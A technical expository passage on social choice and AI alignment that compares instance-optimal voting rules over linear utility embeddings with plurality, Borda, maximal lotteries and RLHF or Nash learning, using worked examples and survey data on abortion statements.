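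The rival with the lowest β determines each option's instance distortion, 1/β, and the rule elects the option for which this is smallest. (The printed proof reverses the sign in the linear program and picks the wrong end of the scale in the last step, but the pseudocode in the extended version has both right.) The full results are:

| Choice | Worst average x | Best option there | Its average utility | Average utility of the choice | Instance distortion |
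|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | b | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| b | 0.8 | a | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| c | 0.3 | b | 0.70 | 0.46 | **1.52** |

The rule elects c, which is certain to have at least 66 percent of the best achievable welfare.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove that the running time grows at most polynomially with the numbers of voters, options and dimensions, and with the logarithm of the required precision. With 25 options there are 600 ordered pairs, and ten halvings determine β to within 0.001, so the plain version solves about 6,000 linear programs. An error of 0.001 in β matters little when the distortion is 1.5, but could shift a distortion of 100 by about 10.

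We can replace the binary search with one linear program per pair by rescaling the voters' vectors so that the chosen option's average utility is 1, then maximising the rival's. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* uses a similar rescaling for distances. Each ranking of 25 options contains 300 comparisons, but we need only the 24 between neighbours, which imply the rest. Voters with the same ranking can also share one set of variables, weighted by their number, so 60 such voters take no more computation than one.

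Adding exact copies of an option does not change the region. In the earlier example with 16 copies of e₁, where plurality elected e₂, this rule elects a copy of e₁. That copy has an instance distortion of 1.38, compared with 67 for e₂.

### Finding the best lottery

A lottery over the options has an expected vector ĉ, the average of the options' vectors weighted by their probabilities. The randomised rule maximises β subject to

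ĉ · v̄ ≥ β(c · v̄) for every option c and every v̄ in F

For any single average voter this is a linear constraint on β and the probabilities, but F usually contains infinitely many average voters. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik therefore use a *separation oracle*, a subroutine that takes a proposed lottery and β and either confirms that they satisfy every constraint or returns one that they violate. The oracle solves one linear program for each option c, minimising (ĉ − βc) · v̄ over F. They combine it with the *ellipsoid method*, which repeatedly cuts down the region that could contain the solution, and prove that the running time is polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

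The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so the implementation uses *column generation*. The algorithm keeps a short list of average voters and finds the best lottery for that list. The oracle then looks for an average voter in F who breaks the claimed guarantee. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that voter to the list and repeats.

In the example, suppose the list starts with x = 0.8. The best lottery for that average voter is to pick a with certainty, which gives β = 1. The oracle checks a against b, finds that a does much worse at x = 0.3, and returns that point. With both points on the list, the best lottery has an expected first coordinate q that makes the two ratios equal:

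0.7 / (0.7 − 0.4q) = 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.6q)

This gives q = 0.568 and an instance distortion of 1.48. The oracle finds no further violations, so the algorithm stops.

A developer can also stop early and know how far the answer might be from the optimum. After the first round, the list shows that the best distortion is at least 1, and the pairwise check shows that a has a distortion of 2.33, so the optimum lies between 1 and 2.33. Column generation could otherwise need a great many rounds on an unfavourable profile. The duality technique of Boutilier and colleagues would avoid the rounds by turning the problem into a single program. With 100 voters, 25 options and ten dimensions, the program would have about 62,500 variables and 25,000 constraints, which ordinary solvers can handle.

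Several lotteries achieve 1.48, since only the expected vector matters. One picks a with probability 57 percent and b otherwise. Another picks the compromise, c, with probability 95 percent and b otherwise. Each voter's expected utility is the same under all of them, even though the first never picks c.

### What the worst case is for this rule

In their AAAI slides, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik list the worst-case distortion of the instance-optimal rule as an open question. The order of this distortion follows from the results for other rules if the algorithm uses the same assumptions as those results. Those results assume that each voter's vector is a weighted average of the options' vectors, but the definition of F does not include this condition.

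We can add this condition and keep the problem linear by treating the weights as the unknowns. The distortion is then at most 2√d for the randomised rule, matching the guarantee of the linear stable lottery rule, and at most d² for the deterministic rule, matching the guarantee of plurality among the uniform projection's options. Without the condition, the algorithm's worst case also includes voters whom the theory excludes, so it may make a different choice.

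The condition can also improve the guarantee for a single choice. Suppose one voter prefers (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). If the voter's first coordinate, x, can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the second option has a distortion of 1.5. If the voter must lie between the two options, x is at most 0.9 and the distortion falls to 1.41.

### Electing an option that nobody ranks first

In the example with 100 voters, a beats both rivals by 60 votes to 40, so plurality, Copeland and any rule that respects majorities elect a. The instance-optimal rule elects c instead, because the vectors show that c is worth at least 0.4 to every voter. Without the vectors, c has no such guarantee and the same criterion chooses a.

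Option c's vector is a weighted average of the other two, (0.6, 0.4) = 0.6a + 0.4b, so a linear voter's utility for c lies between their utilities for a and b. This means c can never be a voter's sole favourite, which is why nobody ranks it first. For the same reason, c can never be the only option with the highest welfare. Option a is best when the average x is above ½, b is best when it is below ½, and all three tie at exactly ½. The rule elects c, even though it is almost certainly not the best option, because the loss from choosing it is limited whether a or b is best.

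Electing c gives every voter the same expected utility as random dictatorship, which would pick a with 60 percent probability and b otherwise. A group that dislikes leaving decisions to chance might prefer c to the lottery.

A supporter of majority rule can object that the worst case for a is very unlikely, because it requires all 60 of a's supporters to be indifferent between the options while all 40 opponents care as strongly as possible. If we draw each voter's x independently and uniformly from the range that their ranking allows, the average will be close to 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Then a is almost certainly the best option, and choosing c loses about 7 percent of a's welfare.

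That calculation assumes that strength of feeling is unrelated to which side a voter is on, but in many disputes the two are related. For example, a minority may object to a response on religious grounds while the majority finds it only mildly amusing. If a developer has reason to expect this, c is a sensible precaution, but a developer with good evidence about the voters' typical utilities would do better to maximise expected welfare.

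The rule also requires a very large majority to elect a. With these three vectors and 100 voters, a wins only if at least 79 rank it first. Minimising regret does not help the majority either, because it selects c. The worst loss per voter is 0.24 for c, compared with 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, and no lottery has a lower worst loss than c.

### Missing comparisons and rankings that do not fit

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik point out that the algorithm also accepts partial rankings, because it uses only pairwise comparisons. This matters for language models, where an annotator who has compared only two of a thousand responses can still contribute one inequality.

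Each missing comparison enlarges the region of possible average voters, so it can weaken the guarantee but never improve it. Suppose 20 of a's 60 supporters submit nothing but still count as voters. Their x could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the lowest possible average falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The rule still elects c, but its instance distortion rises from 1.52 to 1.82. In this example, a single comparison is as informative as a full ranking, because every comparison shows only whether x is above or below ½. With more dimensions, different comparisons give different information about a voter's position.

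The algorithm can misrepresent voters whose rankings do not fit the vectors. Suppose a voter ranks the three options c, a, b. Preferring c to a requires x to be at most ½, and preferring a to b requires x to be at least ½, so x must be exactly ½. A voter at that point values all three options equally, so the algorithm treats someone who strongly wants the compromise, c, as having no preference.

This happens with any number of dimensions, since a voter at (1/d, …, 1/d) values every option at 1/d and so fits every ranking. An impossible ranking does not stop the program, but it can make the guarantee look better than it should. If 100 voters who rank c first join the original 100, the possible averages narrow to between 0.4 and 0.65, and the instance distortion of c falls to 1.25. The reported guarantee improves even though half of the voters contradict the linear model. A developer should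 therefore count the rankings that fit only through ties before relying on the result.

If the program also requires voters' vectors to be weighted averages of the options, a ranking may fit no permitted vector. With only the options (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), every permitted voter prefers the first. A single voter who reports the opposite leaves F empty, so the program has no solution.

### Why vectors of equal length are harder

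The algorithm depends on each F_j being *convex*, which means that F_j contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The set of vectors whose entries sum to 1 is convex, but the set of vectors of length 1 is not. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but the point halfway between them has length 0.71. Possible voters of length 1 lie on a curved surface, where a search for the worst case can stop at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik conclude that the problem probably cannot be solved exactly in polynomial time, and suggest general methods for finding approximate solutions.

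An approximate search is risky here because it may miss the worst case and so underestimate the distortion. It would be safer to search the larger convex set of non-negative vectors that fit the ranking, have length at most 1 and have entries that sum to at least 1. This set contains every permitted voter, so the guarantee would hold, although it might be too pessimistic.

The choice of scaling also affects which option wins. When entries sum to 1, the original 100 rankings can never make c the sole best option. If every vector instead has length 1, c is lengthened to (0.83, 0.55), some voters can rank it first, and the same rankings are enough to show that it is the best option. The 60 voters who rank a, c, b value a at most 0.17 more than c, while the 40 who rank b, c, a value c at least 0.41 more than a. Since 40 × 0.41 is more than 60 × 0.17, c must have higher total welfare than a. A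 similar calculation shows that c also has higher welfare than b.

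## Standard and instance-optimal rules compared on data

An instance-optimal rule gives the best possible guarantee for a given set of votes, but people may gain little from it if the worst case rarely happens. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik compared their algorithms with simpler rules on two data sets, film ratings and opinions about abortion.

### The two data sets

The film ratings come from MovieLens 100K. The researchers factorised the ratings table separately for each number of dimensions d, then drew 20 random sets of votes, each with 100 people and 25 films. In further runs, they fixed d at 10 and varied either the number of people (with 12 films) or the number of films (with 100 people).

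Fish, Gölz and colleagues collected the opinions for a revised version of *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a paper on summarising public debate. In the paper, a language model writes statements and a voting method chooses a short list in which every large, like-minded group finds a statement it agrees with. They recruited 110 US residents through the survey platform Prolific in August 2024. They removed four responses that a language model seemed to have written and two that showed almost no effort. From the rest they picked 100 people who matched the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote.

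These people answered open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements. GPT-4o had written the examples beforehand, under instructions to express five different beliefs in a way that as many people as possible would agree with. Respondents said how well each statement captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The table shows how many people rated each statement highest, with ties split equally:

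| Position of the statement | People who rated it highest |
|---|---|
| A personal decision between a woman and her doctor | 32.5 |
| Legal and accessible, as a woman's right | 27.2 |
| Restricted to certain circumstances | 17.0 |
| Illegal, because it takes a human life | 15.0 |
| Allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards | 8.3 |

Fish and colleagues used the written answers to generate a new list of five statements, which they tested on a second sample of 100 people. They assigned each statement to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik describe their data as 100 people's ratings of five statements. This matches the first sample, since people in the second rated ten statements.

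The comparison covers the deterministic and randomised instance-optimal rules, the uniform projection rule, maximum coordinate plurality, the linear stable lottery rule and several common rules, including plurality. For each rule, the researchers measured both instance distortion (the worst case for the given rankings) and empirical distortion (the ratio at one known set of utilities). (One passage in the paper uses the name "instance distortion" for the second measure.)

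### The optimised rules win on their own measure

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik present their results as graphs and describe them in general terms. On both data sets, the instance-optimal rules have the lowest instance distortion, and their lead appears to grow with d.

This ranking follows from the definition of an instance-optimal rule. The randomised version can't do worse than the deterministic one, because choosing one option with certainty is also a lottery. A different ranking would have meant a bug or too loose a tolerance. The size of the lead is more informative, because it shows how much a developer loses by using a simpler rule.

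Empirical distortion is a fairer basis for comparing the rules because none of them directly minimises it. The researchers note plurality's "surprisingly strong performance in practice" on this measure and do not claim that the optimised rules perform best.

Plurality may do well because real strengths of preference need not follow the pattern that produces its worst case. Random sets of 25 films also contain few near-copies to split the vote. Distortion also stays low when most options are acceptable, even if the best one loses. If the best film averages 4.5 out of 5 and the winner averages 4, the distortion is only 1.13.

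### Where the "true" utilities come from

In the MovieLens test, the known utilities almost certainly come from the fitted vectors. A typical person would have rated only one or two of 25 films drawn at random, far too few for a full ranking.

If so, every ranking in the test fits the linear model perfectly, and each voter's true vector always lies in the set of vectors the algorithm allows. No rule's empirical distortion can then exceed its instance distortion, apart from small numerical errors. The test therefore measures how the rules perform assuming the linear model is right, and doesn't check that assumption.

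The paper does not specify whether the survey's known utilities are the respondents' own ratings or come from vectors fitted to the rankings. Ratings would make the survey a stronger test, because a rule's empirical distortion could then exceed its instance distortion, which would show that the guarantee fails for real people. This cannot happen if the utilities come from fitted vectors.

Using the ratings as utilities would make welfare depend on the numbers assigned to the seven levels. Fish and colleagues point out that these numbers hardly matter for their method, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose everyone rates one statement 3, while half rate another 6 and half rate it 1. The second has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If the top levels were closer together, so that "exceptionally" counted as 4.5 instead of 6, the first would have the higher average, 3 to 2.75.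 Another problem is that respondents rated how well a statement captured their view, which may differ from how much they would want a policy or an AI system to follow it.

Neither test allows for inaccurate option vectors, because both use the same vectors to choose an option and to calculate how bad the choice could be. The paper leaves learning errors and strategic voting to future work. A harder test would hide some of the real film ratings, fit vectors to the rest, and check each rule's choice against the hidden ratings. It would need films that many of the same people had rated.

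### How little five statements can establish

The survey provides one profile on one topic. With five statements, deterministic rules can produce only five outcomes, so many of the rules will probably tie. Even a large gap between two rules would be weak evidence of how they compare on other questions.

This profile also has an easy answer. The two statements with the most support both favour legal abortion, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.88. Fish and colleagues treat the people who prefer either statement as one group. When they counted favourites among only three statements, one for legal abortion, one for restrictions and one against, 62 of the 100 people chose the first. A rule that picks either of the two popular statements will therefore probably do well on the actual ratings, and plurality is likely to pick one of them.

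Plurality would perform worse if the survey had included more versions of the popular position. The two existing versions together have 59.7 favourites. If four versions split these equally, each would have 14.9, and plurality would elect the statement about restricting abortion to certain circumstances, which has 17. Similar statements are common in generated text. Three of the five statements in Fish and colleagues' new list were nearly the same. Exact copies would not affect the instance-optimal rule, so a comparison on the original five statements does not show one of its main advantages.

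Ties in the ratings are another problem. Someone who gives both popular statements a 5 has no recorded preference between them, but a complete ranking must put one first. The algorithm accepts partial rankings, so the rankings could leave out tied comparisons instead.

### Why instance distortion may fall as dimensions are added

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik report that instance distortion falls as the number of dimensions d rises, even though the worst-case lower bounds grow with d. They conclude that using rankings instead of utilities matters less when vectors have more dimensions. However, in their appendix they describe both measures of distortion as "largely stable" when the numbers of voters, options and dimensions change, so the fall may be modest.

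They do not explain the fall. It may occur because a ranking gives more information about a voter when the vectors have more dimensions. Vectors with two entries allow only two rankings of 25 films, three entries allow up to 600, and four allow about 85,000. With more entries, each ranking narrows down the direction of a voter's tastes much further, but not their strength.

Another is that the films' vectors become more alike in ways that matter for welfare. If d is 10 and every entry in every film's vector is between 0.05 and 0.15, every voter's utility for every film is also in that range, so even the worst choice has a distortion of at most 3. With two films at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), a bad choice can have a distortion of 9. The worst-case bounds grow with d because they rely on options at the corners, and films fitted to real ratings may be far from the corners.

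Changing d also changes people's utilities and sometimes their rankings, because each d has its own fitted vectors. A lower distortion at d = 20 than at d = 5 could therefore reflect different fitted utilities.

The survey is poorly suited to studying this effect. Five statements differ along at most four directions, so principal component analysis of the statements alone adds nothing after the fourth component. At low d, the model can fit many respondents' rankings only as ties, which makes the guarantee look better than it should and would hide part of any fall.

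On either explanation, the conclusion about rankings is too strong. The people who rated the films felt just as strongly whatever value of d the researchers chose. One could test this by recalculating the worst case with no votes, allowing every possible voter. If distortion fell by a similar amount, the likely cause would be closer film vectors rather than better use of the rankings.

### The cost of a wrong vector

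The earlier example shows how an inaccurate vector affects the guarantee. Of the 100 voters, 60 rank the options a, c, b and 40 rank them b, c, a. With a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.4), the deterministic rule elects c with an instance distortion of 1.52.

Suppose c is really at (0.95, 0.05), almost the same as a. Nobody's ranking changes. But in the worst case the votes allow, with the average voter at (0.3, 0.7), c has an average utility of 0.32 and b has 0.7, so the true instance distortion of c is 2.19. The developer would have promised at least 66 percent of the best achievable welfare when the votes guarantee only 46 percent.

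In this case c is still the best choice, because a has a distortion of 2.33. If c is really at (0.05, 0.95), all 100 rankings again stay the same, but c's distortion is 3.48 and the rule should have elected a.

Under the randomised rule, the harm from an error in c's vector depends on which of several equally good lotteries the software returns. If c is really at (0.95, 0.05), the lottery between a and b still has a distortion of 1.48, but the distortion of the lottery that picks c with probability 95 percent and b otherwise rises from 1.48 to 2.06. To reduce this risk, a developer could break ties in favour of options whose vectors are more certain.

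More rankings of these three options would not expose the error, since c could be anywhere between a and b without changing any of them. Ratings could expose it, because people would rate c and a nearly the same if the two were nearly the same option. The data from Fish and colleagues allow a simple check of this kind. The two popular statements should be close together in any embedding that a developer uses for the survey. The statement about the first trimester should be further away, because its ratings correlate only weakly with those of the others (at most 0.28).

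Such errors are plausible for text, since Blair and colleagues found that similar wording can mislead ordinary embeddings. A statement that borrows phrases from both camps could end up in the middle even if readers see it as firmly on one side.

### The same rankings with three different winners

A wrong vector can be an accident, but someone could also choose it deliberately. The table uses the same 100 rankings throughout and changes only the vectors, with voters' vectors restricted only by their rankings, as in the published algorithm:

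| a | b | c | Winner | Instance distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | c | 1.52 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | a | 2.33 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | b | 1.60 |

In the last row, the rule elects b, which 60 of the 100 voters rank last. The vectors give b a value of 0.5 for every voter, so it looks like a safe choice. If the developer also required each voter's vector to be a weighted average of the options' vectors, the rule would elect a instead. This requirement doesn't change the results in the first two rows, so whoever supplies the vectors could still decide whether a or c wins.

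Plurality elects a in every row, but whoever supplies the list of options can split a majority by adding similar ones. The instance-optimal rule shifts some of that power to whoever supplies the embedding. Voters can easily see that a list contains four versions of the same answer, but few would notice a change in a vector.

A developer could limit this power by publishing the vectors before anyone votes and testing whether the winner changes under other reasonable embeddings. Dimensions with clear meanings would also help. When Fish and colleagues grouped their respondents, they represented each person by 50 numbers. Each number came from a language model's judgement of how well a short written point, such as a belief or a reason for it, fitted that person's views. People can read and dispute these points, which they can't do with the entries of an ordinary text embedding. The method describes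 only people, so a developer would still need to score the options on the same points.

Another option is to predict ratings directly. Given a respondent's written answers and ratings of four of the statements, GPT-4o predicted the rating of the fifth with an average error of 0.93 on the seven-point scale. When the same person rated two statements differently, the predictions put them in the right order 87.4 percent of the time. This method doesn't assume that utility is linear, but it requires trusting a model's predictions instead of an embedding.

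### Unanimous preferences, majorities and tactical votes

If every voter prefers a to b, an instance-optimal rule can choose b only if b ties with a, and the developer can break that tie in favour of a. This is because a has at least as much welfare as b for every average voter that fits the rankings, so the instance distortion of a cannot be higher than that of b. The result holds even if the vectors are wrong, because the voters' comparisons still limit the possible average voters.

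Maximum coordinate plurality has no such protection. If the options are A = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), B = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and C = (0, 0.5, 0.5), and every voter has the same vector as A, then everyone values A at 0.415 and the other two at 0.275. But B or C has the largest entry in each coordinate, so the rule discards A even though every voter ranks it first.

The instance-optimal rule protects majorities less than plurality or Copeland does, so a developer who promises that majorities will decide should not use it.

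People can also vote tactically under the instance-optimal rule. Suppose the options are at the three corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the votes are as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | a, b, c |
| 35 | b, a, c |
| 20 | c, b, a |

The deterministic rule elects a, which has an instance distortion of 4, compared with 4.86 for b and 10.4 for c. If the 20 supporters of c pretend that b is their favourite, b's distortion drops to 3.45 and a's rises to 4.67, so the rule elects b, which those voters prefer to a. The same tactic works under plurality. Copeland elects b even when everyone votes honestly, because b beats both rivals in head-to-head votes.

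The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that if voters can submit any ranking of three or more options and any option can win, every deterministic rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a false ranking. With few dimensions, the linear model allows fewer rankings, so the theorem may not apply. In the earlier example with two dimensions, a supporter of option a gains nothing by submitting the opposite ranking. Submitting a ranking that doesn't fit the vectors doesn't help either, because the algorithm then treats the voter as indifferent.

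### Running time and explaining the result

The deterministic instance-optimal rule's running time grows fastest with problem size, followed by the randomised rule's. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik describe the times for all the other rules as negligible in comparison, and find that the number of options affects running time most. The deterministic rule is probably slower because, in their pseudocode, it runs a separate search for each option, while the randomised rule runs one search over lotteries.

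This matters for language models, which can generate many more than 25 responses. With 1,000 options, there are 999,000 ordered pairs to compare instead of 600, and each linear program is also larger. A developer could shorten the list first, but the guarantee would then apply only to the remaining options. Hours of computation might be acceptable for a choice made once, such as choosing a written principle for a model, but would not be for a choice made separately for every prompt.

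Plurality is also much easier to explain. Anyone can recount the first-place votes and confirm the winner. To justify electing c in the original example, a developer would have to say that c provides at least 66 percent of the best achievable welfare for any preference strengths that fit the rankings, if the vectors are right. An outside expert could verify this by rerunning the calculation, but most voters would have to trust the expert. A lottery would be even harder to defend to people who dislike its result.

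Ebadian and colleagues developed a method based on quadratic programming for practitioners who prefer a classical rule to the optimal one. In the linear model, the procedure that finds the best option can also calculate the instance distortion of any other rule's choice. A developer could announce plurality or Copeland as the voting rule, calculate the winner's instance distortion, and compare it with the lowest possible figure. If the two are close, the familiar rule does almost as well by this measure. A large gap would be a reason to ask voters how strongly they feel before deciding, which is safer than automatically replacing the winner on the basis of an embedding.

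How much weight to give the calculation also depends on what the vote is for. Boutilier and colleagues say that maximising total utility is not appropriate for every social choice problem. They see their work as a step towards voting rules that software optimises for a particular group, in settings from low-stakes consumer recommendations to public policy. When a group is choosing a film, a poor embedding leads to a wasted evening. If a developer uses the same method to decide how an AI system answers questions about abortion, an error in the vectors could impose a minority's view on everyone who uses the system.

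## Noisy and scarce comparisons

The welfare guarantees described so far assume that people report their preferences without error, and most also assume complete rankings. In real alignment data, an annotator usually compares only a few pairs of responses and might answer differently if asked again. Ge and colleagues point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that the data often does not record which answers came from the same person. These limitations make the data less informative overall, but inconsistent answers can provide information that a perfect ranking does not.

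### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

Suppose people choose more consistently when they care more. In this example, 60 percent of them slightly prefer response a and 40 percent strongly prefer response b:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 | 37% |

If everyone always chose the response they preferred, a would win by 60 to 40 although b has almost twice the welfare. With noisy choices, b wins by 63 to 37, because the people who barely care split almost evenly, while almost all of those who care a lot choose b. If the 60 percent instead valued a at 1 and b at 0, exact votes would still favor a by 60 to 40, but a would win 60 percent of the noisy comparisons instead of 37 percent.

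This only works if the noise reflects how much people care. If the 40 percent were tired and clicked at random, option a would win 57 percent of the comparisons, and their strong preference would have no effect on the result. Difficult wording could have the same effect.

### Individual Bradley-Terry choices

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this idea into a model of training data. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability

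1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Standard reward training uses the same formula with one set of scores for everybody, whereas here each person has their own utilities. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose, and it is different from the β in the training formula, which the developer sets. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at large β they almost always choose the response they prefer. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, at which people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time. The table above uses this value.

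A smaller β makes vote shares more nearly proportional to differences in utility, but also pushes them towards 50 percent. At β = 0.1, option a would win 49.2 percent of the comparisons in the example. A developer would need about 14,000 comparisons to distinguish that from a tie with reasonable confidence, compared with about 60 at β = 4.6.

At higher values of β, vote shares understate strong preferences. When β is 4.6 and the utility gap is 1, the chance of choosing the better response is 49 percentage points above one half. A gap one tenth as large raises the chance by 11 points, more than a fifth as much.

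This can hide the best response completely. Suppose 19 percent of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81 percent value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50 to 50. A slight adjustment to the percentages makes the split exact, and then no number of comparisons would show which response is best if each person makes only one.

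Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with one comparison per person and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. If people answer several comparisons, a rule could look for patterns in each person's answers. Even then, the limit applies to any rule, such as Borda, under which a response that loses to every rival is no more likely to be chosen than under a uniform random choice.

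### Borda and Copeland recover

With exact rankings, Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion. With noisy comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at most the square of the limit above, a bound of order β², and at least about β when β is large. Bradley-Terry training without a penalty chooses the Borda winner, so the same bounds apply to it.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* narrows the gap. It proves that Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most twice the limit, and that Copeland's is also at least about β for large β. The table gives the guarantees for several values of β:

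| β | Chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one | Limit for any rule | Borda, earlier bound | Borda and Copeland, later bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The later bound improves on the earlier bound on Borda only when β is above about 3.8. At lower values of β, where choices are noisier, the earlier bound is still better.

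Rules that use only first choices do much worse. The later paper assumes *Plackett-Luce* rankings, in which a voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu) and fills each later place the same way from the remaining options. Comparisons between any two options then follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose everyone values one response at 1 and 999 others at 0. At β = 4.6, each person ranks the good response first only 9 percent of the time, because there are so many bad ones to pick by mistake. Random dictatorship therefore has a distortion of 11, which would rise to about 10,100 with a million responses.

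Plurality still splits votes among copies. Suppose 97 percent of people value 99 wordings of one answer at 1 and a rival answer at 0, while the other 3 percent have the opposite preferences. The rival gets 1.5 percent of first places and each wording gets 1.0 percent, so plurality elects the rival, which has 1/32 of the best achievable welfare. The distortion of *Pruned Plurality Veto* also grows with the number of options here, although the rule has good guarantees with exact rankings under both utilities and distances.

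These guarantees don't use vectors, but they also hold in the linear model of Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik because utilities there also lie between 0 and 1. In that model, the lower limits for exact rankings grow with the number of dimensions, but if people's choices have a β of 4.6, Borda's bound is 4.69 for any number of dimensions. The guarantee weakens if some people value an option at close to 1 while others choose reliably between options that differ by only 0.02. Choosing the better option 99 percent of the time when the difference is 0.02 requires a β of about 230, which raises Borda's bound to about 230.

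### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* reaches the limit exactly. It assigns probabilities to the options so that people prefer a random draw from the lottery to any given rival at least half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 4/7, B 1/7 and C 2/7. Against A, for instance, B loses by 20 points and C wins by 10, but the lottery draws C twice as often as B, so the expected margin is zero.

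The proof of the welfare guarantee is short. At β = 4.6, a person's chance of choosing x over y exceeds one half by at most

1.149u(x) − 0.49u(y)

The number 1.149 is β/4, the steepest slope of the choice formula, and 0.49 is how far the choice probability rises above one half when the utility gap is 1. Let x be a draw from the maximal lottery and y the option with the highest welfare. The lottery beats y at least half the time, so the average of the expression above cannot be negative. The best option's average utility is therefore at most 1.149/0.49 = 2.34 times the lottery's. Borda's winner only has to do well on average against its rivals, so Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, which squares the ratio.

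A rule that uses only the majority margins, rounded to a fixed precision, needs some randomness to reach the limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* shows that a deterministic rule of this kind has a distortion of at least about 0.625β for large β, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries.

According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of an option do not affect the outcome of a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are. If people consistently prefer one of two paraphrases by a small margin, the lottery treats that margin like any other.

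### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, instead of scoring each response separately. The developer then looks for a language model whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. In practice, developers approach this goal through self-play, training the language model to produce responses that are preferred to those from versions of itself.

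For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. With a penalty, the rival must stay close to the original model too. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same distortion guarantee then holds relative to the best model that moves no further from the original. The proof is nearly the same because that model is one of the permitted rivals.

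The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact solution and that the developer can estimate every pairwise preference. Neither is certain for a language model. The guarantee is still a good reason to take Nash learning seriously, because it holds for any original model and any penalty strength.

### How the penalty can harm reward training

Without a penalty, only the top-scoring response matters. With one, the trained model may hardly be able to produce that response, so its choice among the others matters as well. A simplified version of an example by Gölz and colleagues has three responses:

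| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. At β = 4.6, b wins 5.9 percent of its comparisons with c and a wins 4.8 percent, because b has a few firm supporters. The reward model therefore scores b above a. In direct comparisons, a beats b by 68 to 32, but these are too rare to change the scores.

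If training were unconstrained, it would pick c and the mistake would be harmless. But suppose the original model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c, and the penalty is strong enough to keep c rare. Training then shifts the model towards b, although a has 3.8 times the welfare. Nash learning would choose a, because it uses the direct comparison.

The loss can grow exponentially with β. At β = 10, a similar example with 0.02 percent of people in the minority gives a ratio of 500, but c must appear at least 21,000 times as often as a in the data. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion has no bound in terms of β if the developer does not draw the two responses in each pair independently. They raise a related concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices. The leaderboard shows new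 and highly ranked models more often, and its ranking can be sensitive to which pairs people see.

### Is reward training a decent aligner after all?

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between how often each response appears in the comparison data and how often the original model produces it, and is not inherent to RLHF. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies. For penalty strengths in what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two frequencies match for every response, it is of order β, the best possible order.

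*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the mismatch. If a response is a million times more common in the data than in the original model's output, its log ratio is only about 14. But the bound leaves out constant factors, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether the loss in a particular case would be twofold or twentyfold.

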